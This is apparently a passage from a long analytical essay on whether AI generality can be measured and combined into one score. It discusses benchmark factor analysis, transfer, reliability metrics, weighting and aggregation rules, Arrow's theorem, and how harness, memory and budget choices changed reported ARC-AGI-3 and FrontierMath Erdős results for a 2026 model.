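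The fall from 92% to 80% could come from saturation, where most models score close to the maximum. Once every model gets between 94% and 97% on school mathematics, the differences are mostly luck, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with scores on another. Krakauer explains that a saturated benchmark is useless for factor analysis, but still attributes the decline between these two periods to differences in how companies build their models. With only fifteen models, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

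When he removes the first component from the five main benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations become negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that the general factor hides trade-offs, with models gaining some abilities at the expense of others. But the method produces this result whether or not there are trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remainders then add up to about zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark requires lower ones elsewhere. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −0.25.

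### Subjects are not the parts

The more important limitation is that all these factor analyses compare performance across subjects such as law, algebra and coding. A model that does well in all of them has breadth, but the results don't show whether it also learns new tasks quickly, benefits from experience of other tasks, or copes when someone rewords a request.

A perfect general factor across subjects would leave those questions open. If a hundred assistants each scored the same in every subject, some at 0.5 and others at 0.9, factor analysis would find one factor that explained all the variance. Rewording the requests might still halve the scores of some of the best assistants and leave some of the worst unaffected. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that capability and evenness can vary separately, which is another reason not to assume that the parts rise and fall together.

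Of these studies, Haznitrama and colleagues' comes closest to measuring adaptation. They gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. In one, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Hendrycks and colleagues also use, the model must work out a rule from feedback. After five correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses the model needed, so five guesses score 1 and ten score 0.5.

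The average score on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. This suggests that coping with feedback tends to go with broad ability, though the average also includes a test of completing visual patterns and a search for hidden tokens. The card test itself had a correlation of only 0.24 with another test of how well models cope with a change of task, but with ten models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.76. The card test also has only three or four possible rules, such as matching by colour or shape, so a model can do well by switching between familiar rules without learning anything new.

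The same study contains a better example of parts that do not rise and fall together. In the token search, the model opens boxes one at a time and must avoid those already shown to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.631 when given only images of the boxes, and 0.989 when also given a text description containing the same information. The format made no significant difference for people who took the test. On images alone, the ten models ranged from 0 to a perfect score. On the pattern-completion test, scores for the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the general benchmark average. Predictions based only on standard benchmarks could therefore have been wrong about how well these models would handle images.

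### Training a model on mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that is very difficult to do with people. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve each problem and gets a reward for the right answer. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, which here meant imitating solutions that a larger model had written. They then tested both copies on mathematics, other kinds of reasoning (such as science, coding and planning), and tasks that need less reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

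| Average score | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Other tasks | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 for the second row, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

The two copies ended up only four points apart in mathematics, but on the remaining tasks one improved slightly while the other lost more than half its score. Learning the practised material well therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. An overall average would hide the loss, because with the three rows weighted equally, imitation raised the model's average from 34.5 to 38.7.

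Much of the transfer to other reasoning comes from a single planning test. Both copies' scores on that test rose from 10.7 to above 65, perhaps partly because they had learned to put answers in the expected format. Without that test, reinforcement learning improved other reasoning by 9.5 points and imitation by only 0.9. Formatting might also explain some of the losses. After imitation, the score on a test of spotting invented facts fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and a model can score that low by answering in the wrong format.

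Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 existing models that developers had trained for reasoning. Those trained by reinforcement learning again transferred better, though the models also differed in other ways. Neither result fits the idea that all abilities reflect one fixed quantity, because training on one subject improved some abilities and, when done by imitation, badly damaged others. Both results fit better with the idea that abilities depend on overlapping processes, which training can strengthen or disrupt.

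### Agents that succeed more often

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy with reliability in agents, AI systems that take actions such as changing a database. They tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of varied questions for assistants.

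Reliability here is wider than robustness. The overall score is an average of three parts: consistency (doing the same thing on repeated attempts), predictability (knowing when one is likely to fail) and robustness. For rewording, the robustness score is

$$R_{\rm prompt} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after rewording}}{\text{accuracy before}},\ 1\right)$$

An agent that drops from 80% to 72% gets 0.9, and so does one that drops from 40% to 36%. Similar ratios measure how well agents cope with faults, such as a tool that doesn't respond, and with changes in the surroundings, such as a different date format. Nearly all the agents coped well with both, but they varied in how well they coped with rewording. Rabanser and colleagues say consistency and predictability most need work, so the headline result isn't mainly about robustness.

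These ratios can also miss failures that Majumdar's robustness condition would catch. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, its accuracy is unchanged and it scores a perfect 1, but Majumdar's condition would count the ten new failures.

Part of the lag in reliability may come from how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1. If it improves until it succeeds half the time, its score falls to 0, and it has to succeed every time to get back to 1. They describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this one can fall when an agent gets better. It still fairly describes what a customer would experience, since an agent that works half the time is harder to plan around than one that never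 works.

### Measuring all the parts at once

None of these six studies measures breadth, adaptation, transfer and robustness on the same systems, so we can't tell from them how closely the four rise and fall together. But their results give reasons to doubt that one number would be enough to describe generality. Scores in different subjects are strongly correlated, but transfer depended heavily on the training method, and some models that scored well on text did badly on images.

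A study of all the parts would also need scoring rules that don't themselves create correlations between the parts. Majumdar's adaptation condition also credits systems that could already do the task, so adaptation would appear to rise with breadth even if no system learned anything. His transfer condition would make the best assistants seem to transfer least, because they have little room to improve. A tester could correct for this by measuring transfer as a share of the possible gain. An assistant that went from 0.6 to 0.8 and one that went from 0.9 to 0.95 would then get the same credit, because each made half of its possible gain.

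## Whether the parts can be combined in one score

If testers measured breadth, adaptation, transfer, robustness and resource efficiency on the same systems, they could try to rank those systems by a single score. They would have to put the five results on a common scale, weight them, choose a rule for combining them, and check how much the ranking depends on those choices. Economists have the same problem when they rank countries, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a detailed guide to it.

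### A common scale

The five results come in different units. Breadth is a share of tasks, adaptation might be the number of corrected attempts a system needs, transfer is a difference between two scores, and resource use is measured in hours, memory and money. There is usually more than one way to convert them to scores from 0 to 1.

Suppose one assistant needs 5 corrected attempts to learn a job and another needs 20. If each score is the unused share of a 100-attempt limit, they get 0.95 and 0.80. If each score is the fewest attempts any assistant needed, here 5, divided by the assistant's own number, they get 1 and 0.25. The first assistant leads by 0.15 on one scale and 0.75 on the other, so the choice of scale could easily decide an overall ranking when this score is combined with others.

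### Weights

Suppose the tester has settled the scales. System A scores 0.9 on every part except transfer, where it scores 0.1, and system B scores 0.7 on all five. If transfer has weight $w$, A's weighted average is $0.9 - 0.8w$. With equal weights, $w$ is 0.2 and A leads 0.74 to 0.70. But B leads if $w$ exceeds 0.25, so a tester who considers transfer only slightly more important than the other parts could reverse the ranking.

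The OECD handbook warns that weights in an average are rates of exchange, not measures of importance. If breadth has a weight of 0.3 and robustness 0.1, a one-point gain in breadth offsets a three-point loss in robustness. The practical meaning of a weight depends on the scales used, so a tester who changes the formula for adaptation also changes what its weight means.

The handbook tries several weighting methods on an index that ranks 23 countries by eight indicators of technology, such as patents and internet use. South Korea comes fifth with equal weights, but second with weights based on comparing the indicators in pairs, which favour exports and university education. The Netherlands falls from sixth to eleventh. Finland comes first with every method, though it ties in one, so some results stay the same when the weights change.

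### What each rule lets a system make up for

The ranking of A and B also depends on the combining rule, even with equal weights.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.70 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.70 | B |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | B |
| Must score 0.6 on every part | Fails | Passes | B |
| Number of parts at 0.8 or above | 4 | 0 | A |

In the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on one part makes up for a loss of 0.1 on any other, however low that other score is. The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. Under this rule, A could match B by raising its transfer score from 0.1 to about 0.26 without changing its other scores. If its transfer score stayed at 0.1, A would still lose to B by 0.63 to 0.70 even with perfect scores on the other four parts.

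The geometric mean gives developers more reason to work on weaknesses than the arithmetic mean does. In an example from the OECD handbook, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. A one-point gain on a weak indicator raises the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while a one-point gain on any indicator raises the second country's by 4%.

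The geometric mean still lets strengths offset weaknesses. It is a power mean, and Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that a power mean has the same drawbacks as an ordinary average of suitably transformed scores. For the geometric mean, the transformation is a logarithm. The choice of scale and the choice of rule are therefore connected, since averaging the logarithms of the scores gives the same ranking as taking their geometric mean.

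Under the minimum rule, a high score on one part can't make up for a low score on another. A's transfer score of 0.1 would be its total whether its other scores were 0.9 or 0.2, so only better transfer would raise the total.

A pass-or-fail rule, such as Majumdar's set of axioms, discards differences above the threshold. With a pass mark of 0.6, a system that scores 0.61 on everything gets the same verdict as one that scores 0.99. Counting the parts a system passes has the same problem. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) examine words such as "healthy" and "athletic", which depend on several dimensions. They object to counting because two people can pass the same thresholds even though one is better on every dimension.

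### When an average makes sense

The right rule depends partly on how many of the parts each job requires. Suppose the five scores are the chances of success at five kinds of work. If each job involves one kind, chosen at random, A succeeds 74% of the time and B 70%, so the arithmetic mean is the success rate an employer should expect. If every job involves all five, and the chances are independent, A succeeds only about 7% of the time ($0.9^4 \times 0.1$) and B about 17%. The geometric mean ranks them correctly here because it is the fifth root of the chance of success.

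Averages also have practical advantages. They use all the results, they rise whenever any part improves, and one badly measured score can't ruin them. An office that can buy a specialist to cover a system's weakness has little reason to treat that weakness as disqualifying.

The argument against averaging is that the value of one part may depend on another. According to the OECD handbook, an additive score is valid only if the trade-off between any two indicators doesn't depend on the others. This seems unlikely for generality. An assistant's ability to learn a new invoice format after two corrections is much less useful if it fails as soon as someone renames a column, so the value of adaptation depends on robustness.

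### Fourati's area under the curve

Rather than choose one rule, Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averages over a range of them. The paper uses the power means of a system's $n$ scores, $s_1$ to $s_n$:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at $p = -1$, and approaches the minimum as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. The harmonic mean penalises weaknesses more than the geometric mean does. Fourati plots $\mathrm{AGI}_p$ for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and divides the area under the curve by its width. B's curve is flat, so its final score is 0.70, while A's falls from 0.74 at $p = 1$ to 0.35 at $p = -1$ and gives about 0.57.

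Fourati applies this to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten cognitive domains.

| Measure (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($p = 1$) | 27 | 58 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean ($p = -1$) | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 7 | 24 |

The 58 for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total from Hendrycks and colleagues given earlier. The new measure lowers both models' scores but makes the relative progress look greater, because GPT-5 scores more than three times as high as GPT-4 instead of about twice as high.

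GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it scored zero for long-term memory storage and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together. It is 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with a constant equivalent to a millionth of full marks. The constant is meant to keep the calculation stable, but the result depends heavily on its size. A constant a thousand times smaller would halve the geometric mean, and a constant of 1% would raise it to about 39.

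The area under the curve is less sensitive, but recalculating it from the same domain scores still gives about 22 with a true zero and 36 with a floor of 1%, compared with the published 24. Graders who award whole points out of ten can't tell a system that deserves 0% from one that deserves 1%.

Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise the same. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 58 to 61, while the area would rise from 24 to about 55. Fixing a complete failure reasonably earns extra credit, but it is hard to believe that going from no lasting memory to a poor one more than doubles a system's generality.

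As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that the 24% it gives GPT-5 is closer than the arithmetic mean of 58% to the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on it. The 7% the measure gives GPT-4 is close to that model's 6% on a different test of reasoning. This is weak evidence. Test scores depend on how hard the questions are, so easier puzzles would have favoured the arithmetic mean. Halving or quartering every average would also have produced lower numbers.

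Strict rules also depend on how finely the tester divides the parts. On Hendrycks and colleagues' ten tests of speed, GPT-5 got full marks on three and zero on seven. The arithmetic mean is 30%, but the geometric mean is almost zero. Fourati concludes that the original domain scores are inflated. One could equally conclude that testers should establish that every item is essential before using a geometric mean. The blind historian from earlier would get a geometric mean of nearly zero on a list that included vision, however well she did on everything else.

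Fourati's main argument for strictness is that human abilities depend on each other, as when poor working memory limits reasoning. This is a good reason to worry about particular weaknesses. Fourati also cites the positive manifold, the tendency of people's scores to rise and fall together, but this doesn't support strictness. If a system's scores are all similar, every power mean gives nearly the same result, so the positive manifold doesn't help in choosing a power mean for uneven scores.

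### Two models that swap places

A tester can check how sensitive a ranking is by changing one choice at a time. Fourati's paper includes data for such a check, taken from a table in which Google compared four models from 2025 on 17 benchmarks. The means below are calculated from that table and compare OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
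| Arithmetic mean, all 17 benchmarks | 58.2 | 56.5 |
| Geometric mean, all 17 benchmarks | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| Arithmetic mean without the screen test | 61.7 | 57.8 |
| Geometric mean without the screen test | 46.2 | 42.7 |

GPT-5.1 leads on the arithmetic mean and Claude on the geometric mean, much as with A and B. The reversal comes from one benchmark on understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude 36.2. Without it, GPT-5.1 leads on both means. A firm that wants a model to operate its software should care a lot about that result, but a firm that only wants help with contracts could reasonably ignore it. Neither firm could tell from the totals why the ranking changed.

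### Arrow's theorem

A majority vote among the parts may not produce an overall ranking if a tester only ranks systems on each part to avoid arguments about scales. Suppose the order from best to worst is X, Y, Z for breadth; Y, Z, X for adaptation; and Z, X, Y for robustness. X beats Y on two of the three parts, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so no system ranks first overall.

Awarding points for each place avoids circles, but removing one system can then reverse the order of the others, even though their results haven't changed. The OECD handbook gives an example with seven indicators and four countries, which applies equally to seven tests and four AI systems. Last place on a test earns no points, and first place earns three. The totals are 13 for *a*, 12 for *b*, 11 for *c* and 6 for *d*. Without *d*, first place earns only two points, and the totals become 6 for *a*, 7 for *b*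 and 8 for *c*.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting system can avoid every problem of this kind, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply his theorem to dimensions instead of voters. When there are at least three things to compare, no rule based only on the separate rankings can do all of the following:

- give a complete overall ranking without circles, whatever the separate rankings are
- put one thing above another if it is better on every dimension
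- compare two things without being affected by how a third one does
- prevent any single dimension from always deciding the order whenever it favours one thing over another.

If this applied to generality, we could say that one system was broader or more robust than another, but we would have no acceptable way to say which was more general overall.

The theorem assumes that we know only how systems rank on each dimension. D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain that some rules meet all its conditions if we know more. If we can compare the sizes of differences across dimensions, a weighted average can meet them. If every dimension has a true zero and no negative values, a weighted product works even without such comparisons. For instance, changing hours to minutes multiplies every system's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

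Most parts of generality are measured on scales of this kind. Shares of tasks, numbers of attempts and hours of computing all have a true zero, and a system that needs 20 attempts needs four times as many as one that needs 5. Arrow's theorem is therefore not a good reason to give up on an overall score.

Transfer is the exception, because earlier experience can make a system worse, which gives a negative score. A tester could convert gains between −1 and 1 into scores between 0 and 1, but this moves the zero point, which can change how systems rank when their scores are multiplied. A's transfer score would go from 0.1 to 0.55 and B's from 0.7 to 0.85. The geometric means would then be 0.82 for A and 0.73 for B, so A would move ahead although neither system had changed.

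Some lists of parts also include properties, such as understanding, that are hard to measure on any such scale. Judges might be able to say which of two explanations is better without being able to say by how much. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about mixtures like this. If the dimensions fall into groups with different types of scale, and nobody can compare dimensions across groups, then any rule for combining them that meets several plausible conditions must ignore every group but one.

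Hedden and Nebel think the theorem relies on a mistaken condition, which treats a real change in the things being compared as only a change of units. If every number in a table of lengths doubles, the objects might be twice as long, or the unit might have changed from inches to half-inches, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone. They suggest working with the quantities themselves instead of the numbers. An office could then decide that saving ten corrected attempts is worth as much as coping with rewording on five more jobs in a hundred. That judgement stays the same whether people count attempts singly or in dozens.

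This makes an overall comparison possible, but the office still has to decide how much of one part is worth a given amount of another. Hedden and Nebel don't recommend a particular way to decide this. Even if breadth and robustness both run from 0 to 1, 0.1 of one isn't necessarily worth 0.1 of the other.

### Ranking only the clear cases

A tester who doesn't want to weight the parts can use a partial ordering, in which one system is more general than another only if it is at least as good on every part and better on at least one. On Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains, GPT-5 is more general than GPT-4 in this sense, since it scored higher on seven and the same on three. The result still depends on which domains are included.

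This rule does not rank A against B, or most other pairs of systems if the parts vary independently. With five independent parts and no ties, the chance that one of the two systems beats the other on all five is 1 in 16. This chance is higher when scores on the parts rise and fall together.

Google's table compares four models, and only one of the six pairs has a clear order: Gemini 3 Pro beats its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro also beats GPT-5.1 on 16 of them, but scores 76.2 against 76.3 on the other, a coding test. A tenth of a point seems too small a difference to make those two models incomparable. A tester could treat such small differences as ties, but would then have to decide the largest difference that counts as a tie.

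D'Ambrosio and Hedden think this rule leaves far too many pairs unranked to capture what people mean by words like "healthier". They suggest that such comparisons are usually vague because there are several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions. One thing is definitely healthier than another if it ranks higher under all of them, and it is indeterminate whether it is healthier if it ranks higher under only some.

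This works well for generality too. Suppose testers agree to use weighted averages, with between 10% and 30% of the weight on each part. A's average is 0.82 if transfer gets the smallest weight and 0.66 if it gets the largest, while B's is 0.70, so whether A is more general than B is indeterminate. A third system, C, that scores 0.6 for transfer and 0.9 for everything else would average at least 0.81. C is therefore definitely more general than B by this standard, even though B is better at transfer. C also scores higher than B on the geometric mean with any of those weights. Only a tester who accepted the minimum as a reasonable rule would still have to call the comparison between B and C indeterminate.

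## How far budgets and test conditions change the verdict

The comparison of systems A, B and C assumed that all three took the same tests under the same conditions. A tester chooses how much a system may spend, how long it may run, what it can remember between steps and how many attempts it gets. Each of these choices can change the verdict even if the system stays the same.

When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. A week after the release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the public evidence for Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. The society found no test of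 AGI that researchers generally accept. One proposal, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, lists ten very different tasks and treats success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

The evidence for Astra consists largely of benchmark scores, many of them from OpenAI. They include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

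### Whether resources are part of generality

One reason to include resources in the concept of generality is that anyone can solve a puzzle by trying everything. ARC-AGI-3, the latest benchmark in the series that grew out of Chollet's paper, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that random moves complete the first level of one game once in 355 tries. The designers aimed to keep the chance below one in 10,000 for any level, but with unlimited attempts, a program that pressed keys at random could still solve every game. The paper therefore defines intelligence as efficiency.

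The case for leaving resources out is that their prices can change while the system stays the same. Suppose an assistant can do every job in an office for $20 each, but the office's budget is $10 per job. If chips get cheaper and the cost falls to $9, the assistant meets the budget without having learned anything, so it seems odd to say it has become more general.

These arguments are about different resources. A limit on experience has to be part of the concept of generality, because without one there is almost no adaptation left to test. Money and electricity are costs of running the system, so they belong in the description of the test. Computation is harder to classify because a system can use it as a substitute for experience. For example, an assistant that simulates fifty possible replies from a supplier needs fewer real replies to learn from.

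### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

In each game the system sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn it can press a key, undo its last move or select a cell, though not every game offers all of these. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. An action is a move that affects the game, so the model's internal reasoning and tool calls don't count.

For each level the system completes, the score compares its number of actions, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

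$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken penalizes wasted moves heavily. The paper's text gives 115% as the highest possible score for a level, but the formula allows 132% because it applies the cap before squaring. The discrepancy makes little difference, since a second cap prevents a game's score from exceeding the weighted share of levels completed.

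Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level, and a system takes 20, 25 and 40 actions on the first three levels and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, and its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.64 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} \approx 20\%$$

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level, so people who got stuck don't affect it. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A system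 that scores 100% therefore does much better than a typical member of the public. The comparison is rough because official scores come from a different set of games, which the foundation has described as harder than the public ones in one document and easier in another.

### Two scores on one day

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two sets of results for Astra, each using a different harness. A harness is the software that passes inputs to a model and manages its memory and tools.

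With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can keep using it. The table shows the results at different reasoning-effort settings, with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

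| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Small differences between rows are weak evidence, because the foundation's policy is to base each score on a single run.

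TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large improvement in one generation.

Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, but it cost much more. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, described this as "effectively reaching human parity" in a statement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, about 27 times the $12.78 or so per game attempted that the foundation paid its human testers before bonuses.

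The testing policy on ARC Prize's website in November 2026 limits a single run to $10,000. All twelve Astra runs cost more than that. If the foundation had enforced the limit, neither the 62.7% nor the 99.9% would count.

### Whether the memory belongs to the system

OpenAI had complained in July that the official harness, as it then worked, discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work with these features and uses them in its own products. The human testers also kept their memories between moves.

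The foundation's original objection to harnesses came from an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. With a harness from Duke University, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had designed their harnesses around a few of the public games, and what worked on some games didn't work on others. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had prepared it for the test.

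François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, has since ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings available to every customer, provided the tester reports them and the cost.

This distinction is sensible. An assistant that keeps its own notes about suppliers has learned something about them, while one that works from an outside consultant's manual has mostly benefited from the consultant's work. Astra retained its own reasoning from the game it was playing, so the memory is part of the system being tested. But this means the 99.9% describes the model together with its memory features. TNW objects that OpenAI sells a model, not the assembled system, though it also notes that any developer can use the same features. A firm that connects Astra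 to its own software without those features might see a result closer to the 62.7%.

The lower score is therefore still informative. The foundation thinks a future AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness, and it now publishes both results. One could also treat the change of harness as a robustness test. Astra lost 36 points at maximum effort when the tester changed its memory setup, so its performance isn't robust to that change.

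ARC Prize also tried a third arrangement, in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so the foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### What more money bought in mathematics

Mathematics is a cleaner test of spending because a computer can check a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. It gets one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Astra solved two, and four other models solved none.

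Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the software around it. Across all attempts, Astra solved five.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score excludes the three additional problems because each cost more than the $300 limit to solve. But the full set of attempts cost over $220,000, about eleven times the official run's $20,000, and solved only two and a half times as many problems. The 172 attempts at the other problems all failed. So far, spending more has helped only with a few problems near the edge of Astra's ability.

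Repeated attempts are fair here because Lean shows which one succeeded. An office that asks an assistant for three replies to an angry customer has no such checker, so someone must read all three. The number of attempts is another resource when failures are easy to detect, but otherwise an office should care about the chance of success on the first attempt.

The required format also affects the verdict. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but formalising it took 1.2 million lines of Lean. A system might find a proof but run out of money before formalising it. The benchmark's score therefore measures mathematical discovery and formalisation together.

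By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Those 17 suggest a much more favourable view of whether AI can solve such problems than Astra's official 3% does, but the solutions had no common budget.

### The required success rate

An office must also decide how often a system has to succeed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would take, before a model's success rate falls to a given level. It calls this length a time horizon. Late in 2025, METR published these estimates for two models on the same set of tasks:

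| Model | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

Claude is well ahead if half the attempts are allowed to fail, but slightly behind if only a fifth are. Neither lead is secure, because METR's 95% interval for Claude's longer horizon runs from under two hours to more than twenty. Still, the difference between the columns is large for both models.

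METR fits a curve that can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^k}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The figures in the table imply a $k$ of about 0.59 for Claude and 0.85 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two curves cross at tasks of about 46 minutes, where both models succeed roughly three-quarters of the time. If the curves hold at a 90% success rate, the horizons shrink to about 7 minutes for Claude and 12 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

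A model with a flatter curve fails more of the short tasks and succeeds at more of the long ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would call the model with the steeper curve more general and the one with the flatter curve more capable, as long as task length fairly measures difficulty. An office that wants a single verdict has to first choose the success rate at which to compare the models.

### The five parts for Astra

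The public evidence about Astra is uneven across the five parts of generality.

| Part | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Scores for reasoning, computer use, coding, science and office work | One list of tasks with a pass mark for each |
| Adaptation | Near-perfect scores on unfamiliar games | Tasks with changing rules or no definite end |
| Transfer | Later levels of a game build on earlier ones | A comparison with a copy that lacks the earlier experience |
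| Robustness | A large drop when the harness changes | Results for other alterations, such as rewording |
| Resource limits | Actions, money and time in several tests | One budget that applies to all the tests |

Breadth has the most results, but they are mixed. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, found Astra better than Sol at long office tasks but worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. Whether the declines matter depends on the work a buyer wants done.

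The evidence is strongest for adaptation, because Astra had to work out each game from its own moves. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, said there wasn't yet enough evidence.

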